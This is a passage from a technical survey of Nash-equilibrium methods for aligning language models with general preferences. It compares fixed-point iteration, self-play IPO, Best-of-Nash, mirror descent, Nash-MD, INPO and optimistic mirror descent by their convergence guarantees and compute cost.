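where φ̄₁ and φ̄₂ are the average feature vectors of the two policies. A policy's results depend only on d numbers, however many texts it can produce. Without a KL penalty, some equilibrium mixes at most 2r + 1 responses when Θ has rank 2r. Hazan and Koren list linear problems among those in which an optimisation oracle does lead to efficient online learning, with running time polynomial in log N.

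When μ is the logistic function, the averages can't be moved inside it, so this argument fails, although it is a fair approximation when all preferences are close to one half. In the linear case, the structure reduces the number of best-response calls, but each call still has to find the text whose features point furthest in a given direction, which is not easy.

Most of the 10^500 texts may be nonsense or paraphrases of one another. If a preference model treats all paraphrases of an answer alike, they count as a single action. Nobody has shown how many distinct actions would remain for a typical prompt.

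### Why the KL penalty gives no formula

Written out in full, the fixed-point equation for the Nash policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(P(y ≻ π*|x)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x) exp(P(y′ ≻ π*|x)/β)

The normalising constant Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and every term in it depends on π*, the policy we are trying to find.

Sampling from this formula would be hard even if we knew every win rate against π*. A language model writes one token at a time, and the correct probability for each next token is a ratio of two sums over all possible continuations. Rejection sampling avoids these sums by drawing a response from π_ref, keeping it with probability exp((P(y ≻ π*|x) − 1)/β), and trying again if it is rejected. But this can take up to e^(1/β) attempts on average, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

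With only a few responses, the natural approach is to guess a policy, substitute it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. Wu and colleagues do this in their simulations with six responses. They report that the iteration converged for β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3, but do not prove that it must.

A guarantee exists for larger β. Let f(π) be the policy that the right-hand side produces from π. We measure the distance between two policies by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

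1. Move the opponent a small distance D, from π to π′. Only a share D of its probability has moved, and preferences lie between zero and one, so each response's win rate changes by some amount u(y) between −D and D.
2. The weight that f gives to response y then changes, to first order, by that weight times (u(y) − ū)/β, where ū is the average of u under f(π). Subtracting ū accounts for the change in Z.
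3. Numbers between −D and D differ from their average by at most D on average. Half the sum of the absolute changes in weight is therefore at most D/(2β).
4. A large move is a series of small ones, so the same factor applies to any two policies.

Each application of f therefore multiplies the distance between any two policies by at most 1/(2β). If β is above 1/2, this factor is below one and the iteration converges to the Nash policy from any starting point. At β = 1, the remaining error at least halves with each iteration, so ten reduce it at least a thousandfold. At β = 1/2 or below, this argument does not guarantee convergence.

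The method still converges there on some games. If all preferences lie between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, win rates move only a fifth as much, and the same argument works for any β above 0.1. Wu and colleagues generate their preferences from random positive numbers, which tends to keep them close to one half, so their games were probably easy for this method.

The two cycles from earlier are less forgiving. With a uniform reference policy, linearising f around the equilibrium shows that the iteration moves away from it when β is below about 0.29 in the symmetric cycle and about 0.12 in the lopsided one. For the lopsided cycle at β = 0.1, the Nash policy gives A a weight of 0.43. Starting from the uniform policy, the iteration gives A these weights in turn:

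0.33, 0.69, 0.46, 0.26, 0.35, 0.73, 0.43, 0.24, 0.40, 0.74

The iteration keeps circling because f(π) is the best regularised reply to π, so each step is a softened switch to whatever beats the current policy. Taking smaller steps, as mirror descent does, fixes this.

### Self-play IPO as a stand-in

For a real language model nobody can compute f(π), and Ye and colleagues replace the oracle with a training loss known as self-play IPO (identity preference optimisation). The current policy writes two responses to a prompt, and the estimated preference model picks a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻, at random according to its probabilities. Training then reduces

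[ log( π(y⁺|x) π_ref(y⁻|x) / (π(y⁻|x) π_ref(y⁺|x)) ) − 1/(2β) ]²

Ye and colleagues write η for the KL coefficient in this loss, although η means 1/β in their theory. The loss uses only the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so Z(x) cancels. The gradient treats the two responses as fixed data, even though they came from the policy being trained.

For a pair of responses y and y′, the target for the log-ratio is 1/(2β) when y wins and −1/(2β) when it loses, which averages to (P(y ≻ y′|x) − ½)/β. A least-squares fit over many pairs sets each response's log(π/π_ref) to its average win rate divided by β, plus a constant. If the pairs all come from a frozen policy π, the perfect fit is f(π). Minimising the loss completely before drawing new responses would therefore repeat the fixed-point iteration and circle in the same way. In practice, the policy takes a small gradient step and then draws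 new responses.

Ye and colleagues rely on a proof by Calandriello and colleagues that the Nash policy is the only minimiser of the loss. The proof doesn't establish how many steps training takes to reach that policy, or whether a neural network reaches it at all.

In their implementation, Ye and colleagues also changed the loss above, dividing each response's log-probability by its length, because they found that the original version did not converge normally and performed poorly. For two responses of L tokens each, this has the same effect as dividing the KL coefficient by L. Their setting of 0.1 would then act like 0.001 for responses of 100 tokens. When the lengths differ, no single coefficient makes the altered loss correspond to the original game. They evaluate the trained model by its win rates against other models, which can show that it improved but do not measure its distance from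 the equilibrium that the theorem assumes.

### Solving the game on a sample

An exact solution becomes practical if the game includes only responses that the model has actually written. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, do this each time a user submits a prompt, without changing the model's weights. Their Best-of-Nash method

1. draws N responses from π_ref;
2. asks a preference model to compare every pair;
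3. solves the linear program for the N × N game;
4. returns a response drawn from the resulting mixture.

The method has no KL penalty, but it can only use responses that π_ref produced. Solving the linear program takes time of order N^3.5 log(1/ε).

Their alternative, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated updates, starting from equal weights. In each round it computes every response's win rate against the current mixture, multiplies each response's weight by an exponential of its win rate, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It uses each round's win rates twice, once to update a running set of weights and once to compute the next mixture, and it returns the average of all the mixtures. (Hosseini and colleagues' β controls the size of these updates, not how close the policy stays to π_ref.) Each round takes time of order N², and the number of rounds grows only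 with log N.

For N = 64, N^3.5 is about 2 million basic operations, which a computer does almost instantly, and one round of Nash Mirror Descent takes a few thousand. The comparisons take far more computation. There are 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 pairs per prompt, and a neural network must process the prompt and two responses for each pair. For 60,000 prompts, the size of Ye and colleagues' training set, the total is about 121 million comparisons, or 93 times the number of human labels in *LFQA-HP-1M*. If the preference model favours whichever response comes first, the developer should run each pair in both orders, which doubles the total.

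Approximate solvers can skip some pairs. Ignoring constants, multiplicative weights can find an equilibrium to accuracy ε from about N log N/ε² sampled payoffs. For ε = 0.1 and N = 64, that is about 27,000 samples, more than the 2,016 pairs available. At this accuracy, sampling would save work only above around 1,500 responses per prompt. Hosseini and colleagues suggest choosing the pairs actively instead, but leave this to future work.

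How well does the sampled game represent the full one? Hosseini and colleagues measure the preference model's error ε(x) as the root-mean-square difference from the true preferences on pairs drawn from π_ref. They measure coverage by

C_uni(x) = max over π of the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), with y drawn from π

If N is at least 4 log(2/ε(x)) · C_uni(x), the duality gap of Best-of-Nash is at most 3 ε(x) C_uni(x). For Nash Mirror Descent, the bound is 5 ε(x) C_uni(x).

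The condition is very strict. A policy that always gives the response least likely under π_ref attains the maximum, so C_uni(x) equals one divided by that response's probability. It is therefore at least the number of possible responses. With an error of 0.01, a sample of 64 satisfies the condition only if the model has at most three possible responses to the prompt. For a real language model, the theorem would require more samples than there are possible responses.

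The KL penalty would probably reduce the number of responses needed. The proof uses rejection sampling to imitate an opponent's best reply with responses from the sample, and with a penalty that reply's probabilities are within a factor of e^(1/β) of π_ref's. This suggests that the sample for a regularised game needs to grow with e^(1/β) rather than with the number of texts. At β = 0.1, that still means about 22,000 responses and 240 million comparisons for a single prompt.

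Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor, given the same imperfect preference model. Suppose the model rates y₁ slightly better than every other response and rates all other pairs as ties. In reality, y₁ might be the best response, or y₂ might narrowly beat it. The model's ratings and the size of its error are the same in both cases, so an algorithm cannot tell them apart and does best by giving y₁ half the weight. The resulting gap is proportional to ε(x) C_uni(x). Hazan and Koren's lower bound concerns computing time, but this one comes from a lack of information, so an online learner can overcome it by collecting fresh labels but not by doing more computation.

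In experiments the sampled game does much better than the theorem promises. Hosseini and colleagues drew 64 responses from an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model and had another language model judge the chosen response against a reference answer, with draws counting half:

| Method | TLDR (summaries) | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
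| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

On the summaries, Best-of-Nash came close to a version of the model fine-tuned on preference data. Each dataset contributed only 100 prompts, so the differences between the two methods are well within the noise. The comparison with a single reference answer also measures average performance, so a policy can do well on it and still lose badly to some other opponent. The gains show that choosing among 64 responses helps a lot, but they are weak evidence that the choices are close to a Nash policy of the full game.

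Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can recover a good response that π_ref almost never generates. Fine-tuning can recover such a response because the policy that generates the samples changes during training.

### The bill for a full run

An online learner calls the oracle once per learning round, and an iterative solver goes through many inner iterations per call. The total computing cost is roughly

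learning rounds × inner iterations × (generation + preference queries + gradient steps)

plus the cost of refitting the preference model each round. The table compares one call over 60,000 prompts. The figures for self-play IPO assume ten passes through the prompts, with one pair of responses per prompt in each pass. Ten is an illustrative choice, since no theorem says how many passes are enough.

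| Solver | Responses generated | Preference queries | Pairs used for gradient steps | Game it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-Nash or Nash Mirror Descent, N = 64 | 3.8 million | 121 million | None | 64 sampled responses per prompt, no penalty |
| Self-play IPO, ten passes | 1.2 million | 0.6 million | 0.6 million | All responses, if training converges |

Preference queries take most of the compute in the first row. If each response is 100 tokens long, the model generates 6,400 tokens per prompt and the preference model processes about 403,000, not counting the prompt. A smaller preference model would reduce this. On the summaries, Hosseini and colleagues got similar win rates with PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, and with an 8-billion-parameter preference model. In self-play IPO, the three terms in brackets are much closer in size, and the number of passes matters most.

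The number of learning rounds varies far more than anything in the table. Ye and colleagues ran three rounds, which at ten passes per call would take 3.6 million responses and 1.8 million preference queries. That is feasible for an academic group. The 20 rounds in the earlier worked example of their theorem would take 24 million responses and 12 million queries. Greedy sampling, with ten full passes after each of 60,000 labels, would take 72 billion responses and 36 billion queries.

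Solving a sampled game avoids that rapid growth, because the learner only needs a policy for the current prompt. Each label then requires 64 responses and 2,016 queries, and the total for 60,000 labels matches the first row of the table. However, the learner then plays the equilibrium of a different game from the one in the theorem.

A more accurate solver also helps little while the preference model is poor. If the estimated win rates are off by 0.05, reducing the solver's error from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers Dudík and colleagues' bound on the final shortfall only from 0.11 to 0.101.

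Ye and colleagues restart self-play IPO from the initial model in every round. This is also wasteful, because the new preference estimate may differ only slightly from the last one. A learner could instead keep its policy and improve it a little each time the estimate changes. The total computation would then no longer be multiplied by the number of inner iterations, provided that each small improvement moves the policy towards the equilibrium rather than around it.

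## How does mirror descent approach the equilibrium without an oracle?

Mirror descent keeps a single policy and, in each round, moves it a short way towards responses that beat its current version, without ever solving the preference game outright. A regret argument shows that the average of all the policies produced can reach the equilibrium, with or without a KL penalty. A separate argument shows the same for the final policy alone, but it requires the penalty.

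### Learning by playing yourself

In 1999, Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire showed that a player who keeps adjusting to past payoffs can approximately solve a zero-sum game. In their argument, regret is the extra payoff the player would have earned by using the best single policy in every round, against the opponents it actually faced. The learning guarantees above used the term differently, for the sum of each policy's shortfall against its strongest opponent. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret in Freund and Schapire's sense grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, whatever the opponents do.

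Suppose that in round t the policy π_t plays a copy of itself, and that there is no KL penalty.

1. The policy ties with itself, so it earns exactly one half in every round.
2. A fixed policy π would have earned P(π ≻ π_t) in round t. The regret is therefore at least the sum of P(π ≻ π_t) − ½ over all rounds, for any π.
3. Let π̄ be the average policy, which picks one of π_1, …, π_T at random and answers with it. The win rate of π against π̄ is the average of its win rates against the individual policies, so the sum in step 2 equals T(P(π ≻ π̄) − ½).
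4. No opponent can therefore beat π̄ with a probability above one half plus regret/T.

The duality gap of the average policy π̄ is at most twice the regret divided by the number of iterations T, a bound that goes to zero for any no-regret algorithm. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2024) extends the proof to the regularised game. The inequality still holds there because the KL divergence is convex, so the average policy's penalty is no larger than the average of its components' penalties.

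In a general zero-sum game, this method takes two learners, one for each side. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a preference game needs only one. If two copies of the same algorithm start from the same policy, each is trained on its win rates against an identical opponent under the same rules, so both make the same update. They therefore stay identical in every round, and the second copy is redundant. Using one learner halves the memory needed for the policies and avoids training two networks against each other, which is known to be unstable.

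How fast the average improves depends on the algorithm. For mirror descent without a penalty, the standard analysis bounds regret/T by

D/(ηT) + η/8

where η is the step size and D is the largest KL divergence from a competing policy to the starting policy. If the starting policy is uniform over N responses, D is log N, and the best step size brings the bound down to √(log N/(2T)). Holding every opponent to a win rate of 55% then takes 220 rounds with three responses and about 230,000 rounds with 10^500. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of texts, as it did for the multiplicative-weights solver, which is the same method under another name.

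### The update

To find the next policy, mirror descent maximises the following over π, leaving out the prompt to keep the notation short:

η Σ_y π(y) [P(y ≻ π_t) − β log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y))] − KL(π‖π_t)

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the target in this form. The term in square brackets measures how much the policy would gain by giving response y slightly more probability. This gain is higher if y often beats the current policy, and lower if the current policy already gives y much more probability than π_ref does. The final term keeps the new policy close to the current one.

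Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that probabilities add up to one, gives log π(y) = log π_t(y) + η[…] + a constant. Collecting terms gives the update:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

Zhang and colleagues write 1/η for this η and τ for β.

At the largest step, η = 1/β, the current policy's exponent is zero. The update becomes π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/β), which is exactly the fixed-point iteration f that circled the equilibrium in the lopsided cycle. With a smaller step,

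log π_{t+1} = (1 − ηβ) log π_t + ηβ log f(π_t) + constant

so the policy moves only a fraction ηβ of the way, in log-probabilities, towards its own softened best reply. The Nash policy stays put under every step size, since it is its own softened best reply. The step size determines whether other policies get there.

Each round is a much more familiar problem than the one a Nash oracle solves, because π_t stays fixed as the opponent and win rates against it serve as the reward. As Munos and colleagues point out, the update is the policy that maximises ηP(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π‖π_t^mix), where

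π_t^mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ)

is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. This is reward maximisation with a KL penalty, except that the reward and the policy in the penalty change from round to round. Developers already train language models on problems of this kind, though they solve them only approximately.

### How large a step?

The symmetric cycle shows why smaller steps help. The calculation below comes from none of the papers, but it needs only the update formula. With a uniform π_ref, the Nash policy gives A, B and C a weight of 1/3 each at every β. Let d be the current policy's deviation from those weights, and suppose it is small. One update changes d in two ways:

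- The penalty pulls the policy back towards π_ref and shrinks d by a factor of 1 − ηβ.
- The win rates push the policy sideways. If B is too common, A gains weight because it beats B, and C loses weight because B beats it. This push is at right angles to d and η/√12 times as long.

By Pythagoras' theorem, each step therefore multiplies the length of the deviation by

√((1 − ηβ)² + η²/12)

For small steps, the pull reduces the squared length roughly in proportion to η, while the push increases it in proportion to η². A small enough step therefore always lets the pull win, provided that β is above zero. At β = 0.1 the formula gives:

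| Step size η | Factor per step | Rounds to shrink the deviation a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (full step) | 2.89 | Never |
| 5 | 1.53 | Never |
| 2 | 0.987 | About 510 |
| 1 | 0.945 | About 120 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | About 720 |

Mirror descent converges for step sizes below about 2.14. A step of 1 is close to the best choice and removes about 5.5% of the deviation each round. A full step nearly triples the deviation, and the policy then circles the equilibrium at a distance where the small-deviation formula no longer applies. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.01, only steps below about 0.24 converge, and even the best of them needs about 11,500 rounds for the same thousandfold reduction.

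With no penalty, the factor is √(1 + η²/12), which is above one for every step size. The policy spirals outwards, and this holds for large deviations too. Without a penalty, one update changes the KL divergence from the uniform policy to π_t by

log of the average of exp(η(P(y ≻ π_t) − ½)), with y drawn from π_t

The exponent averages zero because the policy ties with itself, so by Jensen's inequality the change is never negative. The change is zero only when the policy is uniform.

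The average policy still does well in this game because the individual policies circle the equilibrium and their errors largely cancel. If mirror descent starts from weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and takes 278 steps of size 0.2, the regret bound guarantees that no opponent beats the average policy more than 55% of the time, even though the final policy is further from uniform than the first.

### Why developers want the final policy

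A guarantee for the average policy is awkward to use with a language model. The average policy is a mixture of the output distributions of T networks, and averaging the networks' parameters doesn't generally produce that mixture. To use it directly, a developer would have to store every network and pick one at random for each prompt. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 278 copies would need about 4.4 terabytes. The developer could instead distil the mixture by training one network to imitate responses sampled from all of them, but that requires another training run and introduces errors.

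Swamy and colleagues avoid the issue in their theory by assuming that the class of policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of permitted policies is also permitted. Networks of a fixed size do not generally satisfy this. Munos and colleagues tried Nash-EMA, a substitute that needs fewer computing resources and uses a moving average of the trained network's past parameters as the opponent's parameters. They describe this as a first-order approximation to a mixture of past policies, so it can be inaccurate when the parameters change a lot.

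The average policy needs many rounds to be good, but the storage it requires grows with the number of rounds. Storage is not a serious obstacle if training lasts only a few rounds, but the regret bound is then weak. After three rounds in a game with three responses, it still allows an opponent to win 93% of the time.

### SPO, Nash-MD and INPO

Three algorithms for preference games build on these ideas, and they differ in the game they solve and the opponent they use. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), by Swamy and colleagues, solves the game without a KL penalty. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, write its update in closed form as

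π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

starting from a uniform policy. This is the mirror-descent update with β = 0. In practice, SPO draws several responses from the current policy, has a judge compare them, and rewards each response with the share of the others it beats. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then raises that reward. Swamy and colleagues developed SPO for agents that take sequences of actions, and tested it on simulated control tasks rather than language models. The convergence theorem covers only the average policy, and the symmetric cycle shows that the final policy can indeed get worse.

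Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, solves the regularised game and has a guarantee for the final policy. It plays each round against the geometric mixture π_t^mix instead of π_t:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t^mix(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t^mix))

The mixture is a slightly more cautious version of the current policy. Munos and colleagues prove that each round satisfies

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π*‖π_t) + 2η²

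With a constant step size, the two terms on the right balance when the divergence is 2η/β, so the bound stops improving there. They therefore shrink the step over time, using η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)), and obtain

KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1))

Nash-MD needs shrinking steps to reach the Nash policy, and a tighter proof would not change that. With a constant step, it settles on a policy that is the softened best reply to the mixture, whereas the Nash policy is the softened best reply to itself. In the lopsided cycle at β = 0.1 with a uniform reference, a constant step of 1 settles at a weight of 0.448 on A, compared with 0.434 in the Nash policy. The difference disappears as the step goes to zero.

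Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), by Zhang and colleagues, uses the plain mirror-descent update in the regularised game, starting from π_ref and taking the current policy as the opponent. They replace the exact update with a regression loss on pairs of responses, but prove their convergence rates for the exact update.

Those proofs assume that log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) stays between −B and B for every response and every policy the algorithm can produce. Let D be the largest KL divergence from any permitted policy to π_ref, and let C be the larger of Bβ and 1. After T rounds with a suitable constant step, the duality gap of the average policy is at most of order C√(D/T). Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many rounds. For the final policy, the step sizes that Nash-MD uses give

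KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 32C²/(β²(T + 1))

For exact updates, the log-ratio assumption holds automatically with B = 1/β, which makes C equal to 1. The difference between the largest and smallest values of log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)) across all responses starts at zero. Each update multiplies this difference by 1 − ηβ and adds at most η, since win rates lie between zero and one, so it never exceeds 1/β. This bound isn't guaranteed for a neural network that only approximates the updates, where a few responses with extreme probabilities could make B very large.

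With C = 1, INPO's bound for the final policy is four times Nash-MD's, but INPO's opponent is much easier to sample because it is the current policy, from which the language model generates responses directly. Sampling from Nash-MD's geometric mixture is as hard as sampling from the Nash formula, so Munos and colleagues sample from an approximation.

### Faster convergence with a constant step

The guarantees for the final policy look poor because they require so many rounds. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence from π* to the final policy is 0.005, every opponent's win rate against the final policy is within 0.05 of its win rate against π*. At β = 0.1, Nash-MD's bound reaches a divergence of 0.005 after 160,000 rounds and INPO's after 640,000. In the symmetric cycle, however, a constant step size near 1 converged within a few hundred rounds.

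Nan and colleagues prove a much better rate for plain mirror descent. If the constant step size satisfies

ηβ + η/(4β) ≤ 1

then each exact update multiplies KL(π*‖π_t) by at most 1 − ηβ, with no leftover term. The largest step that satisfies the condition is 4β/(1 + 4β²), or about 0.385 at β = 0.1, and it reduces the divergence by at least 3.8% per round. Starting from π_ref, where the divergence is at most 1/β = 10, it reaches 0.005 within 194 rounds. This holds for any preference game, however many responses it has.

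The leftover term disappears because preferences are symmetric. If we could update the policy against the next policy instead of the current one, the preference terms in the proof would cancel exactly, and the penalty would bring the policy closer to π*. Using the current policy introduces an error proportional to how far the policy moves in the round. The KL terms outweigh this error when the steps are small enough. Optimistic mirror descent reduces the same error by predicting the next round's payoffs, and *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) uses it to obtain fast convergence even without a penalty.

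Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, show that convergence is faster still when preferences are nearly additive. Preferences are additive if each response has a score r(y) such that

P(y ≻ y′) = ½ + r(y) − r(y′)

Let s be the smallest error with which any choice of scores can fit this formula across all pairs. (Koriyama and Liang state their results in terms of s/β, which they define as a seminorm.) Giving every response the same score leaves an error of at most one half, so s lies between 0 and ½. With three responses, s is a third of the sum of the margins above one half, counted in order around the cycle with losses as negative margins:

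| Preferences | s | Minimum fall in KL per round at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric cycle | 0.5 | 3.8% |
| Lopsided cycle | 0.233 | 15.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, with A over B and B over C both at 0.6 | 0.0026 | 99.9% |

The last column uses their theorem, in which each round divides KL(π*‖π_t) by at least 1 + (β/s)². In the worst case, s = ½, this matches Nan and colleagues' rate exactly. When s is very small, one round brings the policy almost to the equilibrium, as we should expect when scores describe the preferences well and the game is close to ordinary reward maximisation.

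Koriyama and Liang's algorithm uses a different opponent from INPO. In each round, it computes the softened best reply f(π_t), then takes a mirror-descent step against that reply instead of π_t. The step size that gives the fast rate is β/(β² + s²) in the notation above, so the developer has to know s to choose it. Koriyama and Liang also prove that full steps converge when s is below β. The earlier argument for the fixed-point iteration guaranteed convergence only for β above ½, so their result extends the guarantee to weaker penalties when preferences are close to additive.

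It is unclear how much this helps with language models. Calculating s exactly is hard when there are many responses, though Koriyama and Liang give simpler quantities that estimate it to within a constant factor. s also depends on the worst set of responses, however unlikely they are under π_ref, so a single triple that forms a perfect cycle anywhere among the possible texts raises s to ½, the worst case. Liu and colleagues show that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, which suggests that s could be large even when scores fit most comparisons well.

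| Method | Opponent in each round | Policy covered | Guarantee for exact updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Current policy, no penalty | Average | Gap of order √(log N/T) |
| Nash-MD | Mixture of current and reference policies | Final | KL ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)) |
| INPO | Current policy | Average | Gap of order C√(D/T) |
| INPO, shrinking steps | Current policy | Final | KL ≤ 32C²/(β²(T + 1)) |
| Mirror descent, constant step (Nan and colleagues) | Current policy | Final | KL falls by a factor of 1 − ηβ per round |
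| Koriyama and Liang | Softened best reply to the current policy | Final | KL falls by a factor of 1/(1 + (β/s)²) per round |

### What the rates leave out

All of these rates are measured in rounds and assume that each round's update is exact, which is infeasible over the space of all texts. In practice, each round is a training run on a sample of responses, and the resulting policy differs from the one in the theorem.

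These errors accumulate over rounds. Suppose each approximate update leaves the KL divergence higher by ε than the exact update would. With a contraction of 1 − ηβ per round, the divergence then settles at up to ε/(ηβ). For the largest step that Nan and colleagues' condition allows, this is 26ε at β = 0.1 and about 2,500ε at β = 0.01. A weak penalty therefore requires both more rounds and more accurate updates.

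The number of rounds grows roughly as 1/β². The constant-step bound guarantees a KL divergence of 0.005 after at most 4 rounds at β = 1, 194 at β = 0.1, and about 25,000 at β = 0.01. If each round used one pair of responses for each of 60,000 prompts, 194 rounds would take 23 million responses and 12 million preference queries. That is about 20 times as many of each as in the ten-pass run of self-play IPO considered earlier, and the updates would still be noisy with only one pair per prompt.

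As Nan and colleagues observe, most analyses of these dynamics also take the preference function as known, which sets the statistical problem aside.

The INPO experiments are far from the theorems' conditions. Zhang and colleagues trained for three rounds with, in the notation used here, β at about 0.0017 and a step size of 200. At that β, exact updates would diverge in the symmetric cycle for any step size above about 0.04. The bound for the final policy after three rounds, which assumes shrinking steps, is 2.9 million, although the starting KL divergence, from π* to π_ref, can't exceed 600. These figures probably exaggerate how far the policy moves, because a network trained briefly at a low learning rate falls far short of the update its loss describes.

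Koriyama and Liang suggest why a few rounds might be enough. They study the fixed-point iteration, which takes full steps from π_ref, when s/β is small. The first step solves a reward-maximisation problem in which a response's reward is its win rate against π_ref. The second step adds the main correction for preferences that scores cannot explain, and later steps change the policy much less. At INPO's β, however, s/β is below one only if the margins around every triple of responses add up to less than 0.005. Even the mild Bradley-Terry preferences in the table exceed this limit, with margins that add up to 0.0077.

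## What do optimistic and extragradient steps gain, and what do they cost?

Plain mirror descent trains against the current policy, but the next opponent is the updated policy. Because of this delay, successive policies spiral away from the equilibrium of the symmetric cycle when β is zero, and the step size has to shrink along with β when β is small. Optimistic methods correct for the delay by predicting the next opponent's payoffs, and extragradient methods do so by taking a trial step first. Both have faster convergence guarantees than plain mirror descent, at least in some games. But these guarantees bound the number of rounds of exact updates, not the number of labels, queries and gradient steps a developer needs.

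### Predicting the next opponent

In 2013 Alexander Rakhlin and Karthik Sridharan showed that a learner with predictable payoffs can have much lower regret than one facing arbitrary payoffs. Two years later Vasilis Syrgkanis and colleagues applied this to games in which every player learns the same way. Each player changes its policy only a little per round, so the payoffs from one round are a good prediction of those in the next.

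Let r_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t) be the win rate of response y against the policy of round t. Without a KL penalty, optimistic mirror descent keeps an auxiliary policy π′_t alongside the policy it plays:

π_t(y) ∝ π′_t(y) exp(η r_{t−1}(y))

π′_{t+1}(y) ∝ π′_t(y) exp(η r_t(y))

The first line acts on the prediction that win rates will be the same as last time. The second updates the auxiliary policy with the win rates that actually occurred. Eliminating the auxiliary policy gives a single line:

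π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η[2r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y)])

*A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) uses this form with losses in place of win rates. The bracket equals r_t plus the latest change in r, so it extrapolates the win rates one round ahead.

The symmetric cycle shows the effect. The figures below come from none of the papers, but they follow from the update formulas. If we treat a small deviation d from the uniform policy as a complex number, the sideways push from the win rates is a·d with a = iη/√12. Plain mirror descent with β = 0 multiplies d by 1 + a each round, and at η = 1 the deviation grows by a factor of 1.041. The optimistic version gives

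d_{t+1} = (1 + 2a)d_t − a·d_{t−1}

The larger root of z² = (1 + 2a)z − a sets the long-run factor per round, whose size for η up to √3 is

√((1 + √(1 − η²/3))/2)

At η = 1 this is 0.953, so the deviation shrinks by about 4.7% a round and falls a thousandfold in about 144 rounds. Plain mirror descent needed about 120 rounds at β = 0.1, but the policy now approaches the equilibrium of the unpenalized game. Step sizes above 2 still diverge, because the opponent then changes too much between rounds for the last payoffs to approximate the next ones well.

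### How the bound improves from 1/√T to 1/T

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed INPO, brought this method to language models as Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO). Their analysis in Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, bounds the regret against any fixed policy by

D/η + η Σ_t ‖r_t − r_{t−1}‖² − (1/4η) Σ_t ‖π_t − π_{t−1}‖²

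D is again the largest KL divergence from any policy to the starting policy. The first norm is the largest change in any response's win rate, and the second is the total change in the policy's probabilities.

In the corresponding bound for plain mirror descent, the middle term contains the payoffs instead of their changes. It therefore grows in proportion to ηT, which limits plain mirror descent to a duality gap of order 1/√T. In self-play, a response's win rate can't change by more than the opponent's policy does, so for η ≤ ½ the negative term cancels the middle term with payoff changes. This leaves a regret of at most D/η however long training lasts, and dividing by T gives a duality gap of order 1/T.

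The theorem states the bound as 4√D/T, with η equal to the smaller of ½ and √D. When D exceeds one, however, the proof supports only 4D/T, because the step size is then ½ and D/η is 2D. The difference is large for text. With a uniform starting policy over 10^500 responses, D is about 1,151, so the bound is about 4,605/T instead of 136/T. The gain over plain mirror descent is still considerable:

| Best opponent's win rate | Responses | Rounds, plain | Rounds, optimistic |
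|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 3 | 220 | 44 |
| 55% | 10^500 | 230,000 | 46,000 |
| 50.5% | 3 | 22,000 | 440 |
| 50.5% | 10^500 | 23 million | 460,000 |

The proof is short because a preference game has constant-sum payoffs and identical players. Both copies of the learner have the same regret, so each one's regret is half the sum. In a general game, one player's regret can be large while another's is negative, so a bound on the sum does not bound either player's regret. Syrgkanis and colleagues could bound each player's regret only by a term that grows like T^(1/4). Ha gives a bound for the same update that does not grow with T, but does not specify how it depends on the number of actions.

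ONPO's 1/T guarantee covers the average policy, although the algorithm returns the final one. In the original paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the final policy may not converge, because their game has no KL penalty. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, they also claim that the last iterate converges linearly, meaning that the final policy's error shrinks by a constant factor per round. They do not mention any conditions on the game there.

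They left out the penalty because their cancellation fails when it is included. The payoff then contains log(π_t/π_ref), which can change a lot for a rare response even when the policy as a whole barely moves. They argue that the penalty is unnecessary because each update already stays close to the previous policy. But small steps can add up, and without a penalty nothing limits how far the ratio of two responses' probabilities can drift over a long run. With the penalty at β = 0.1, exact mirror descent from π_ref never changes that ratio by more than a factor of e^10.

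The theorem also does not cover the experiments. Zhang and colleagues used a step size of 100 for three or five rounds, but the proof requires a step size of at most ½, and the method diverges on the symmetric cycle above 2. As with INPO, a briefly trained network probably changes much less than it would under the exact update.

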